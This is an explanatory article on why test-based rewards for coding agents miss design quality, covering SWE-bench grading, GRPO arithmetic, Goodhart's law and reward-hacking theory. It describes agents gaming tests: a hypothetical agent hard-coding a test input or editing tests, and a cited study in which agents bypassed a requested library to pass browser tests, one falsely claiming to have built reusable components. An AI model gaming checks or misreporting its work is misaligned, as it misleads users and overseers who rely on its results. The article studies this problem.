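# When code passes its tests but is badly designed: rewards for coding agents and what they miss

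## Tests, coding agents and design quality: the background

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands over many steps to complete a programming task. Its developers train and evaluate it largely by running tests on the code it writes. Tests check what the code does when it runs, but not how it is organised, which matters to whoever has to read and change it later. An agent can therefore earn full marks for a tangled or repetitive solution that an experienced engineer would send back.

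Commercial tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code let developers hand a task to an agent from the command line. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists assessing code quality and maintainability, beyond correctness, among the field's continuing challenges.

### From an issue to a patch

Work on a shared software project often starts with an issue, a short written bug report or feature request. Someone edits the code and records the edits in a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. They submit the patch to the project for review as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which patches the project accepts, then merges or rejects it.

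A coding agent writes a patch to resolve an issue. It starts with the text of the issue and a copy of the repository, the folder that holds the project's code. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how the agent navigates the repository, edits code and runs tests, and how the final state of the code becomes its answer. The agent may repeat these steps many times and undo earlier edits, but the usual grader evaluates only the final patch.

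A unit test is a small program that calls one piece of code with a known input and checks the result. Take an online shop that charges 5 dollars to ship any parcel, and an issue asking for free shipping when a member orders a parcel under 2 kg. A patch might leave the shop with this function:

```python
def shipping_fee(weight, member):
    fee = 5
    if member and weight < 2:
        fee = 0
    return fee
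```

One test checks that the fee on a member's 1 kg parcel is 0. It fails on the old code, which returned 5 for everyone, and passes on the new code. Another test checks that the fee on a non-member's parcel is 5. It passed before the patch and should still pass afterwards.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* on this before-and-after pattern. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests with and without its solution and dropped those in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

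To grade an agent's patch, a script restores the codebase to its state before the original pull request, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs all the tests. The fail-to-pass tests check the change that the issue asked for, and the pass-to-pass tests check that earlier behaviour still works. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The codebase has about 400,000 lines, and the human solution changed about 15.

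The maintainers who merged the original pull request could consider everything about it, including its structure, but the benchmark keeps only the tests. It never compares the agent's patch with the human one, which Jimenez and colleagues count as an advantage because it leaves a model free to find a different solution. They also excluded tasks whose tests call a function that the human solution had introduced, since an agent was unlikely to guess its name. The remaining tests reach new code only through functions that already existed, so how a patch divides its work among new functions does not affect the grade.

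Scores in this format have risen sharply. The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes as a human-validated subset of 500 tasks. That month OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning the subset, partly because of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the tasks and their solutions in training. OpenAI had also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected working patches. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but by July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Better tests would measure behaviour more accurately but still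 would not assess design.

### Why tests became the usual reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and a program gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the steps in higher-scoring attempts more likely and the steps in lower-scoring attempts less likely. This process repeats over a large collection of tasks.

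The standard way to train coding agents, according to Xu and colleagues, is to give a reward of 1 if the final patch passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. The algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same task. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this signal is strongest when about half of the attempts succeed. Xu and colleagues used this method to raise the success rate of an open model with 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0% to 34.6%.

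*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than fifty papers and found that rewards based on running the code dominate. Tests are attractive because a properly working test returns the same result every time, without relying on a model's judgment. If a second model does the scoring instead, its scoring can drift, and the agent may learn to exploit its weaknesses. If a program scores the agent's code by its resemblance to a known solution, a near-copy with one fatal error can score well. Tests also already exist, since developers write them for their own use.

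Tests are more practical than human review because no maintainer could review every attempt in a training run. But running a large project's tests after every attempt still takes a lot of computing time. Masud and colleagues therefore class issue resolution among the tasks whose checks need a lot of computation, and some research groups replace part of the testing with quicker signals. Tests also miss some design problems. According to the survey, a program can "behave correctly while remaining hard to understand".

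### Design quality, and one attempt to count it

Design quality is how well code is structured for the people and agents who must read, change and extend it. Maintainability is the part of design quality that concerns how easily and safely the code can be changed later. An engineer who objects to a patch on these grounds can usually point to a specific problem in the code, even though the terms sound vague.

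Suppose the shop's checkout page, invoice and confirmation email all show a shipping fee. An agent that pastes the member rule into all three places has created duplication. When the shop moves the limit from 2 kg to 3 kg, somebody must find every copy, and if they miss the one for the invoice, it can show a different fee from the checkout page. If the email code instead works out the fee by reading the checkout page's internal variables, it has a dependency that engineers call coupling, and a programmer who rearranges the checkout page can break the emails. A pricing rule in the email code is also a misplaced responsibility, because nobody looking for shipping prices would open that file.

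Another common complaint is that functions are too large. If one function validates the order, works out the fee, charges the card and sends the email, a programmer has to understand all four jobs before changing one. A patch may also ignore the project's conventions, for example by doing its own currency rounding when every other file calls a shared helper. These faults need not change what the shop's customers see. Each of them is also acceptable in some settings. For example, two blocks of code may look alike but have different reasons to change, and merging them makes later work harder.

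Engineers have long wanted to measure design quality with numbers. A static metric is a number that a program computes from source code without running it. The best-known example is cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe (1976) proposed in *A Complexity Measure* as a better limit on the size of a function than its length. McCabe argued that 50 lines can hold 25 "if" statements in a row, which allow up to 33.5 million different routes through the code, and that only a tiny fraction of these will ever be tested.

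Complexity can be computed by hand in a few seconds, by counting the conditions on which the code can branch and adding one. The single "if" in `shipping_fee` tests two conditions joined by "and", whether the customer is a member and whether the parcel weighs less than 2 kg, so its complexity is 3. McCabe derived the rule from graph theory. If each unbranching stretch of code is drawn as a point and each possible jump between them as an arrow, the complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of points, plus two. With each condition as a separate point, `shipping_fee` has five arrows and four points, which again gives 3.

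McCabe asked programmers to split or rewrite any function that scored above 10, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical". He exempted long lists of independent cases, which score high but are easy to read. In one real-time graphics system he found functions with scores as high as 64, and their ranking by complexity closely matched the project members' ranking by reliability. The members had picked those functions because they were troublesome, so the match is suggestive at most. NIST, the US standards institute, later reported that numerous studies had linked the measure to errors. But longer functions tend to have more branches and more errors, so it is hard to tell how much the branching itself contributes.

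Adding plain statements does not change the number, so a thousand lines without a branch score 1. The number also does not depend on names, whether a function is in a sensible file, or whether the same rule appears elsewhere. If an agent pastes the member rule into three short functions, each can stay far below McCabe's limit.

### What users see and what the next developer meets

In *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* (2019), the software writer Martin Fowler separates the quality that customers can see from the quality that only developers can see. He imagines two applications that predict flight delays. They do the same job, look equally good and have hardly any defects, but one has tidy source code and costs 10 dollars, while the other has messy source code and costs 6. A customer has no reason to pay the extra 4 dollars on the day of purchase. A few months later, the tidy application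 is gaining a new feature every week, while the developer of the messy one is struggling to release even one.

Fowler distinguishes external quality, which users can perceive, from internal quality, which only developers see. Behavioural tests measure external quality because they call the code and check the result, as a user would.

The extra work caused by poor internal quality is usually called technical debt. The metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), an account of building financial software. Cunningham observed that immature code "may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer" and still slow down all later work. He compared shipping such code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up a project if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code, and every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest.

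Fowler's *Technical Debt* (2019) illustrates this with a numerical example. A feature that would take four days in a clear codebase takes six in a confusing one, and the two extra days are the interest. Cleaning up first would take five days, so a single feature would take nine days in total instead of six. With three similar features, cleaning up first would save one day, taking 17 days instead of 18.

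Technical debt slows developers down only when they have to work on the code in question, so it does more harm in parts of the program that change often. The harm from a badly designed patch therefore depends on what happens to the project afterwards, which a grader cannot know when the patch comes in. The size of the harm is also uncertain. Fowler's estimate that poor code slows a team down within weeks comes from asking skilled developers, and he concedes that nobody has a good way to measure a team's output.

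### Failing, cheating and passing with a poor design

Complaints about agent-written code often run together problems that have different causes. The shipping issue can produce all of them.

An agent might reverse the comparison and give free shipping to parcels over 2 kg. The test with the 1 kg parcel then fails, so the test-based reward is 0, as intended.

Or the agent might find out that the test uses a 1 kg parcel and add a line that returns 0 for members' parcels of exactly that weight. It might also edit the test itself, if nothing prevents it. Either way, the tests pass and the reward is 1, but a member with a 1.5 kg parcel still pays 5 dollars. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

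An agent can also implement the rule correctly for every weight and every customer, but paste it into the checkout page, the invoice and the email. Members get the free shipping on light parcels that the issue asked for, so the agent hasn't cheated. The only problem is that the code is harder to maintain than a version that keeps the rule in one function.

Cheating and poor design can be hard to tell apart. If an agent stops a crash by catching and discarding the error, without repairing the cause, one reviewer may call that a cheat and another a clumsy fix. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A further test with a 1.5 kg parcel exposes the hard-coded answer, and locking the test files stops the agent from editing them. Neither measure helps with the pasted rule, because it produces the same fees as the well-organised version for every possible order and so passes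 the same tests of those fees.

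## How a test-based reward treats two designs that both pass

During training, patches that pass the same tests also earn the same reward. Take a reporting tool that exports a monthly sales report as a CSV file, which is a plain-text table, and an issue that asks for JSON and HTML as well. One attempt at the task gives each format its own file and leaves a short function to choose between them:

```python
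WRITERS = {"csv": csv_file.write, "json": json_file.write, "html": html_file.write}

def export(report, fmt):
    return WRITERS[fmt](clean(report))
```

Another attempt does everything in one long function:

```python
def export(report, fmt):
    if fmt == "csv":
        ...  # 50 lines that clean up the figures and write CSV
    elif fmt == "json":
        ...  # 50 lines that clean them up again and write JSON
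    elif fmt == "html":
        ...  # 50 lines that clean them up again and write HTML
```

The tests call `export` on a sample report and compare the result with the expected file. Both versions produce the same three files, so both pass. But the tangled version repeats the clean-up code in three places, which is the same fault as in the pasted shipping rule.

### One training step

A training step starts with the model attempting the exporter task several times, say eight. The attempts differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Suppose two attempts are modular and pass, four are tangled and pass, and two fail because their HTML is broken. A script runs the tests on each final patch and records 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The training algorithm then works only with these eight numbers, unless the developers have added a separate term for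 quality.

A common choice of algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each attempt with the others in its group. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, the number that decides how the attempt will affect the model:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

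Six of the eight attempts pass, so the mean reward is 0.75. The passing attempts are 0.25 above the mean and the failing ones are 0.75 below it, which gives a standard deviation of 0.433. The six passing attempts, two modular and four tangled, therefore all get the same advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.577, while the two failing attempts each get −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.732.

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, in the usual set-up, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. In a tangled attempt, the lines that clean up the figures for the third time get the same +0.577 as the lines that write correct HTML.

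As the model improves, each remaining failure gets a larger negative advantage. With seven passes and one failure, the failure's advantage is −2.65 and each pass gets only +0.38. Once all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. He and colleagues point out that such a group contributes nothing to the update, apart from any penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The model then stops learning from the exporter task, even if most of the passing attempts are still tangled.

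### What happens to the mix of designs

Even when the advantages are equal, the rest of the training recipe determines whether the model keeps producing one modular exporter for every two tangled ones.

Many recipes include a drift penalty. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives by setting the derivative for each output to zero. The logarithm of the new probability then equals the logarithm of the starting probability plus reward/β, plus a constant that is the same for every output. In other words:

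new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model writes a passing modular exporter 25% of the time, a passing tangled one 50% and a failing one 25%. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of each passing design by e², or about 7.39, and leaves the probability of failure unchanged. After rescaling to total 100%, the model writes 31.9% modular, 63.8% tangled and 4.3% failing exporters. Failures are much rarer, but the ratio of modular to tangled exporters is still 1:2.

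*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum becomes the starting model with its failing outputs filtered out. In the exporter example, that model writes the modular design one third of the time and the tangled design two thirds of the time. If the developers drop the penalty, as some recent recipes do, there is no single best model. A model that always writes the modular exporter gets an average reward of 1, and so does one that always writes the tangled exporter.

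Which of these equally good models training reaches depends on the steps it takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner called a softmax policy. It has one adjustable score per outcome, and each outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. They prove that under plain gradient ascent on the average reward, the log of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

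pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Both exporter designs have a = 0.25. The log of the tangled-to-modular ratio therefore grows at 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, even though the rewards are equal. After one step of size 1, the tangled share has risen from 50% to 54.5% and the modular share from 25% to 25.6%. Both designs gain at the expense of the failures, but the tangled one gains more because the model produces it more often and so reinforces it more often.

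Sinha and colleagues conclude that this kind of learner inevitably collapses onto one outcome. On the exporter task, the collapse would be slow because the advantages shrink towards zero as failures disappear.

An experiment on mathematical proofs, not software design, gives some evidence of a similar bias. In it, He and colleagues used GRPO to train a model that writes formal proofs, with 32 attempts per problem and a small drift penalty. They checked how the probability of each correct proof had changed on the first 800 problems. Training tended to raise the probability of proofs that were already likely, and almost never raised that of the rarest correct ones. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because GRPO's objective does not inherently favour likely solutions. Sinha and colleagues instead blame the objective of maximising average reward.

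Dymetman also warns that the fixed ratio may not hold in practice, because a real model usually cannot represent the ideal filtered distribution exactly. In a toy example with five possible outputs, one candidate model passes 93% of the time and stays close to the original mix of correct answers. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When β is small enough, the objective ranks the second model higher for its slightly better pass rate, even though it loses nearly all of the variety.

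Sinha and colleagues propose a correction that divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome. In their simplified setting, training would then settle at half modular and half tangled exporters. He and colleagues propose reducing the reward for correct answers that the model is already likely to give. Either correction would help the modular exporter here, but only because it is the rarer design. If the starting model mostly wrote modular code, the same correction would push it towards tangled code.

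The arithmetic shows that when two designs pass equally often, the reward gives the agent no incentive to choose the better one. This argument is idealised, because a real coding agent writes thousands of tokens rather than choosing between two labelled designs, and an update from one task changes its behaviour on others. None of these papers measured how the share of well-structured code changes during training.

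### When one design passes more often

The designs may not pass equally often. Developers usually limit how many steps or tokens an agent may use, and the modular exporter requires more files and connections between them. Suppose the model tries the modular design a third of the time and finishes it correctly within the limit in 60% of those attempts, while its tangled attempts pass 90% of the time. The overall pass rate is 80%, with a standard deviation of 0.4. In a large group, modular attempts then have an average advantage of (0.6 − 0.8) / 0.4 = −0.5, and tangled ones have +0.25. Training therefore discourages the modular design, even though the tests don't check the code's structure.

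How far the mix shifts depends on what the model can learn. If it can learn to imitate the modular attempts that finished in time, the optimum for a very small β is again the starting model with its failures filtered out. Of every 100 starting attempts, about 20 modular ones and 60 tangled ones pass, so the ratio of modular to tangled attempts goes from 1:2 to 1:3.

If the model can choose only the design, and luck decides whether it finishes in time, the shift is much larger. The pass rate then replaces the reward in the formula, and with β = 0.1 the ratio becomes about 1:40. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They treat attempts that training reinforces together as one strategy. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one,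 despite the drift penalty.

Speed doesn't necessarily favour tangled code. In a long task where the agent keeps returning to the same files, a clean structure could help it finish, and the same calculation would then reward that structure. But the exporter task ends as soon as the three formats work, so the agent never has to add a fourth.

### When the tests themselves are wrong

Real tests make mistakes, though the discussion so far has assumed they don't. They can pass an incorrect solution (a false positive), which reinforces the wrong behaviour during training, or fail a correct one (a false negative), which punishes the right behaviour.

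False negatives can penalize good designs directly. Suppose the exporter tests replace the file-writing call inside `exporter.py` with a fake one that captures the output. The tangled version writes its files from `exporter.py` and passes. The modular version writes them from `html_file.py` and neighbouring files, so the fake call captures nothing and the tests fail. Four attempts now pass and four fail, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The tangled attempts get +1, and the working modular ones get −1, the same as the attempts with broken HTML.

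OpenAI found many tests of this sort in its audits of coding benchmarks. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, it examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced implementation details that the task had never specified. One task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of Python code read type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which appeared in the original patch but not in the task description, so a working solution with a different function name failed before the tests checked any behaviour.

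In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not mention. For one problem, the original patch to a mathematics library had fixed three issues, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI's July audit of SWE-bench Pro covered 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents classed 200 tasks as broken, with a researcher making the final judgment, and human engineers classed 249 as broken. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

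According to OpenAI, the tests are strict because developers wrote them to validate one particular change, not to define a standard that any good solution could meet. When such tests constrain the code's structure, they enforce the original author's choices, good or bad.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) addresses the same problem in training data. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, builds tasks automatically from GitHub pull requests, using the same before-and-after check as SWE-bench. That check shows that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it, but not that they match the written request. The team therefore also assesses each task for instruction clarity (whether the request gives an engineer enough information to know what to do) and instruction-test alignment (whether the tests check what was requested).

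Some tasks fail badly on these questions. One task's instruction was only the words "do-while loop", but its tests also required support for an unrelated operator. Another instruction referred the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. A third described a package that crashed on import when an optional library was missing, but the tests checked physics calculations. A fourth task's tests required an output message containing the original author's spelling mistake.

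To filter out such tasks, the team built a judge model that can open the repository, run commands, and read the tests and the original patch. The team compared its verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Across five set-ups, the judge scored 91 to 95 on clarity but only 75 to 81 on alignment, which requires working out what the tests cover. Its alignment score was highest when it was given examples and the original patch.

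The team then trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning with and without the filter. With it, the model did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The judge also rated tasks the model never solved as faulty much more often, so some tasks seemed hard only because they were badly graded. These benchmarks also grade by tests, and many SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, which weakens the comparison.

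The filter makes the reward more accurate about behaviour, but it would keep the exporter task because the instruction is clear and the tests match it. Both designs would still earn 1. Whether the tangled exporter counts as a false positive depends on what the person who filed the issue wanted. The Qwen Team acknowledges that the true intent of a task can include project conventions and maintainers' expectations that the instruction leaves out. This is part of the wider problem with using a measurable stand-in for a goal. The team also counts cheating on tests as a special case of false positives, and monitors the agent's actions separately to catch it.

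### Building to the test

Agents often see test results while they work and are graded on them afterwards. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied how this affects what an agent delivers. The three Microsoft researchers asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI collection in a different web framework. The original, about 5,800 lines of code, served as the specification. The researchers asked for a reusable library of separate building blocks, not "monolithic demos".

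The researchers wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. A browser cannot display a library by itself, so the tests run on a demo application that is supposed to use the library. A correct library with a simple demo would pass all 222.

They ran two versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI agent, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with GPT-5.5, three times in each of three conditions:

- Without the tests, the agent had to verify its own work and decide when it was done.
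- With the tests and a warning, the agent could run them at any time but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The instructions called the tests a development aid and "not as the goal".
- With the tests and no warning, the instructions dropped that caution and some of the advice on how to work. They still asked for a reusable library.

A test score cannot show whether the demo uses the library, so the researchers also audited the code. They checked whether the demo called the library for the table's row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation, or contained its own copy of each behaviour. Where it had its own copy, the library's version was either missing or unused.

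The researchers confirmed the audit by disabling parts of the library and rerunning the tests. In one Claude run whose demo used the library for resizing, the number of resizing tests passed fell from 29 to 17. In a GPT run whose demo had its own copy of the resizing code, all 29 still passed. Disabling the 12 library parts that the researchers had classed as unused never changed the test results.

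| Condition | Agent | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Parts that bypass the library (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests, with warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests, with warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests, no warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Tests, no warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

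Without the tests, each of the six runs produced a real library that was missing 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents wrote their own unit tests, but these did not exercise the table as a user would. No agent delivered a demo, so the researchers built a small application around each library to score it.

With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs passed at least 221 tests, but in seven of the 12 the demo bypassed the library for at least one part. The one run that passed fewer than 221, a GPT run, never used the tests. It delivered a genuine library that passed 161, much like the runs without access to the tests. Another GPT run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library, but its closing message still listed reusable table components among the things it had built. In another run, the agent wrote midway that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can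 observe".

Claude followed the request more closely, and with the warning in place it never bypassed the library. But its work was less complete in other ways when it was given tests. In each of the three runs where it was given no tests, Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of unit tests and included the file needed to publish the library as a package. In the six runs where it was given tests, it did neither. Part of the change in packaging came from Claude choosing different build tools.

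The tests improved behaviour, raising scores from at most 189 to nearly 222, but they harmed what the user had asked for. Ma and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because the tests were sound and the agents could not read the tests' source code. They still suspect that the agents knew they were working to pass the tests instead of doing what the user requested.

The study covers one task and two agents, with three runs per condition, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how common it is. It also involved no training. The agents used the tests as feedback within a single session, and the researchers leave open whether earlier training on test-based rewards caused the agents' behavior.

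A stricter test could catch the missing library. When the researchers scored the runs that had no demo, they loaded each library into their own application, where a library without sorting would have failed. This takes extra work because each agent organised its library differently, so each library needed its own adapter. Even with this stricter test, a library with one tangled 1,700-line function behind a tidy public interface would pass.

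## Why measurable stand-ins lose qualities that take judgement

Test results are a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of their actual goal, which is working code that people can maintain. Economists and statisticians studied proxies long before coding agents existed, and their work helps explain when optimising a proxy harms the goal.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

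In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers try to use them for control. In the more familiar version, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version gives a reason. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, each of which can make a proxy for code quality unreliable.

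Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, rates the readability of patches, and each rating equals the true readability plus a random error. A developer who keeps the top-rated patch out of a hundred selects partly for readability and partly for lucky errors. If true readability and the errors follow bell curves with equal spread, patches rated 2 points above the mean are on average only 1 point above it in true readability. The chosen patch still tends to be more readable than one picked at random, but less readable than its rating indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

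Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range where anyone has observed it. In ordinary projects, shorter functions may well be easier to read. But an agent rewarded for short functions could keep splitting them until each holds a single line, and a reader would have to open forty functions to follow one calculation.

Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. If careful programmers write clear code and also write more comments, the number of comments predicts clarity. An agent that adds a comment to every line raises the number without making the code clearer. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which teaches the students nothing.

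Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different goals. In French-colonial Hanoi, the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A coding agent could similarly defeat a simple duplication detector by renaming the variables in each pasted copy so that the text no longer matches. Attempts that happen to escape the detector get a higher reward, so training makes them more likely even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

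The damage depends on the kind of error in the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the strong form becomes more likely when the gap between proxy and goal has a long tail, meaning that very large errors are not very rare. So a judge model that is usually off by a point or two is less dangerous than one that is usually accurate but gives full marks to any patch with an impressive enough summary.

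Developers may also see real gains at first and wrongly conclude that the proxy is safe. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation gets stronger or reverses exactly once, so it can rise and then fall.

### When a better score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this worry into a precise definition. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a trained model is a policy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that changing from A to B raises the proxy and lowers the true reward:

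proxy(B) > proxy(A) and true(B) < true(A)

Their simplest example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms it cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is worth more. Roughly, it is safe to leave things out of the reward only if together they matter no more than any single thing that is rewarded. A test-based reward leaves out names, structure, duplication and convention.

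The exporter task shows why chance makes the problem worse. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a modular exporter that passes the tests, 0.5 for a tangled one that passes and 0 for one that fails. The tests give 1, 1 and 0. If three models each always write a different one of these kinds, the tests score the first two equally but never rank a worse model above a better one, so among these models the tests are an unhackable proxy.

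Real models vary from one attempt to the next. A model that writes a modular exporter 90% of the time and fails 10% of the time scores 0.9 on both the tests and the true reward. A model that always writes the tangled one scores 1 on the tests and 0.5 on the true reward. Moving from the first model to the second raises the test score by 0.1 but lowers the true reward by 0.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward forms an even slope over the space of possible behaviour. Unless both slopes face the same way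 or one is flat, some change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other.

The result still holds if the set includes only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies, subject to a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected.

The theorem proves that a harmful change exists, but it doesn't show whether training will find it or how much harm it would do. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it also counts behaviour that training would never reach, and they note that developers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice. They recommend limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating trained models before deployment.

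A later definition, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), depends on whether training left the model worse than before. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but the optimised policy earns less true reward than that base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict.

The earlier starting model writes 25% modular, 50% tangled and 25% failing exporters, for a true reward of 0.5. If training only filters out the failures, the true reward rises to 0.67, so this isn't hacking, even though the proxy is hackable. If training collapses onto the tangled design, the pass rate rises from 75% to 100%, but the final true reward is still 0.5.

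### Paying for one duty and not another

Test-based training can also change how much effort goes into design. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. They begin with a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills on the tests. Some teachers may cheat, as one in South Carolina did by passing test answers to her students, but the critics' worry applies to honest teachers too.

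In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to give each duty. The worker does some work willingly, without a bonus, and adds effort to a duty until the burden of doing a little more would equal the extra pay.

Consider a programmer who puts effort t into passing tests and effort d into design, with this cost:

cost = ½t² + ½d² + c·t·d − k·(t + d)

The number k represents willingness to work, and c represents how the duties interact. If c is positive they are substitutes, so that more effort on one makes the other more costly. If c is negative they are complements, so that effort on one makes the other easier. The employer pays a bonus of 3 per unit of test effort and nothing for design, which it can't measure. The programmer's best choice then solves two equations:

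t + c·d − k = 3

d + c·t − k = 0

In the table, k is chosen so that the programmer gives 4 units to each duty when there is no bonus.

| How the duties interact | c | k | Test effort with bonus | Design effort with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Independent | 0 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The same bonus halves design effort in the first row and raises it by half in the last. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best size for the bonus. In this example, if the employer can measure test effort without error, the best bonus is the value of a unit of test effort minus c times the value of a unit of design effort. If these values are 1 and 2, the best bonus is 0 for substitutes, 1 for independent duties and 2 for complements. For substitutes, the employer should therefore pay a flat salary, even though it can measure test effort perfectly.

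Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support for this in how businesses pay people. Fast-food chains typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales. Franchisees also benefit from the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason not to run it down for quick sales. The evidence is indirect, since chains may have other reasons for paying this way. Like a restaurant, a codebase is an asset whose value is hard to measure, but a coding agent in training usually has no stake in it once the task ends.

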